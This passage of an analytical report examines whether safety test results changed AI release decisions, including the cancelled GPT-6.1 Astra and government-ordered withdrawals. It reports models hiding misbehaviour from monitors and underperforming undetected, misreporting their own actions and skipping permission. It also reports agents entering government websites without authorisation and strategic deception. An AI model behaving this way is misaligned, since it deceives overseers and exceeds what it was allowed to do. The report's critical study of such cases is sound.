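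OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway. It relied mainly on evidence that Astra behaved better than the earlier model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. The argument is circular if the model can hide its misbehaviour from the tests. OpenAI replied that it had seen the evasion mostly when testers told the model to evade. That is a fair reason to think evasion is less likely without such instructions, but it doesn't restore the lost ability to check.

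### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it had got worse at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

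Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. Zeff, in the Wall Street Journal, described it as a cancellation and reported that OpenAI was turning to the safety of later, more capable models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also described a decision not to release it.

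This case meets the standard for crediting a test better than any other. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, the company cited them within weeks of a planned launch, and it gave up a product that was in some ways its best. The timing is suspicious because cancelling the launch suited the company's message that week. Executives were due at the White House the next day, where they signed the accord on superintelligence, and Altman was about to address OpenAI's annual developer conference. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. But the company could have conveyed the same message in a speech, without giving up the product.

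A better rival explanation is that the model was a poor product. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its own work or takes steps nobody approved, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. Faults like these make a model both less safe and less useful, whereas a model that can write a working cyberattack may be very attractive to customers. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if a dangerous-capability test result were the only reason not to release a profitable model.

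OpenAI also published no score that a model had to reach. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which the company had released less than four weeks earlier. As with Mythos Preview, the tests changed the decision because managers took them seriously, and outsiders can't tell what standard OpenAI will apply next time.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of its expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. It withdrew the update within days, called the launch a mistake and promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as reasons to block a release. OpenAI appears to have acted on that promise when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

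### Models the US government held back

In June 2026, a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. This is the only known case of a government forcing a company to withdraw a frontier model over a safety finding. The order reportedly came after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, shared a report with the administration. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the report described a way to bypass the safeguards and gain access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried about China using it.

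According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's institute, private testers and company staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks.

In this case the government acted after a finding, but the finding does not explain its response well. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns had led to the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By this account, the government was reacting to the company's conduct as much as to the flaw. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year over limits on military use of its models.

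The controls were lifted in stages. More than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), and everyone else followed within days.

In the same weeks the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approved releases. The government published no test result that justified the limits on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability High, the same rating it had given several models released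 without such limits.

### Rushed, late and missing tests

The best-documented case of a launch date taking priority over testing is GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had sent invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. It published the system card in August, almost three months after the release.

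The Wall Street Journal also reported that September that a later analysis had found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI had published an overall rating of medium, and its policy allowed it to release models with that rating. If the newspaper was right, rushing the tests led to a wrong rating as well as tiring the staff.

Testing time for later models was sometimes just as short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3 had less than a week, while GPT-4 testers had had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation speeds up question sets and programming tasks, but it can't do much to shorten a trial with people or give an expert more time to think of an attack.

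Companies have released some models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025)). Skipping the report is reasonable if a model is less capable than ones the company has already tested, but GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and the company alone decided what counted as frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report the following month.

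Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release in February 2026. The model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model. In April, Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how far it could trust the model's written reasoning.

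### The cases compared

The last column gives a judgement of how well the test result explains what happened.

| Model | Result | Action | Who decided | Main rival explanation | Credit to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Medium risk after about a week of tests | No change | OpenAI | Not needed | None |
| Claude Opus 4, early version, 2025 | Frequent strategic deception | Further training; outside tests not repeated | Anthropic | Staff already knew of the problem | Partial |
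| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Biological threshold not ruled out | Added safeguards | Anthropic | Cost | Strong |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Possible High capability in biology | Added safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards already planned | Partial |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Found and exploited unknown software flaws | Restricted access | Anthropic | Cost, publicity | Strong |
| Fable and Mythos models, from June 2026 | Dangerous cyber and biology skills | Safeguards for Fable, restricted access for Mythos | Anthropic | Selling to two markets | Fairly strong |
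| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Reported way round the safeguards | Withdrawal for 18 days | US government | Distrust of Anthropic | Weak |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | No published result behind the limits | Restricted access, then broad release | OpenAI, at the government's request | Political pressure | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber tests, 2026 | Critical capability | Delay, safeguards and limits on advanced use | OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in | Fairly strong |
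| GPT-6 Astra, monitoring tests, 2026 | Could underperform undetected | Mainly disclosure | OpenAI | Not needed | Little |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | More deception and unauthorised action | Cancellation | OpenAI | Poor product, political timing | Strong, for tests of behaviour |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | 90.5% on a hacking test | Training material removed; score fell to 81% | Moonshot | Removal planned before the test | Unclear |

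### Decisions that outsiders never see

Tests may have changed more releases than the public record shows, because it includes only the cases that somebody chose to publicise or leak. A company that finds a problem early can fix it or drop the model without telling anyone, and outsiders will not notice a delay if no launch date was public. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, but explained this only in March 2023. It did not cite a test result, so the case shows only that a long delay can go unnoticed.

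The record could also overstate how often test results changed release decisions. Nearly all the favourable cases rest on the companies' own accounts of why they acted, and a company has more reason to announce that it postponed a launch than that it ignored a warning. The GPT-4o case became public because employees talked to reporters. Confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal presumably keep other such cases private, and outside testers who see only a late version of a model may not know what staff found in earlier ones.

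Governments could fill part of the gap, since their testers see models from several companies. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Without such reports, outsiders have one less way to find out what was known about a model before its release.

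Medicine partly solves the same problem by requiring researchers to register most drug trials in advance, along with the outcomes they plan to measure, so others can see when a result is missing. AI companies do not register when they plan to release a model or what test result would change that plan.
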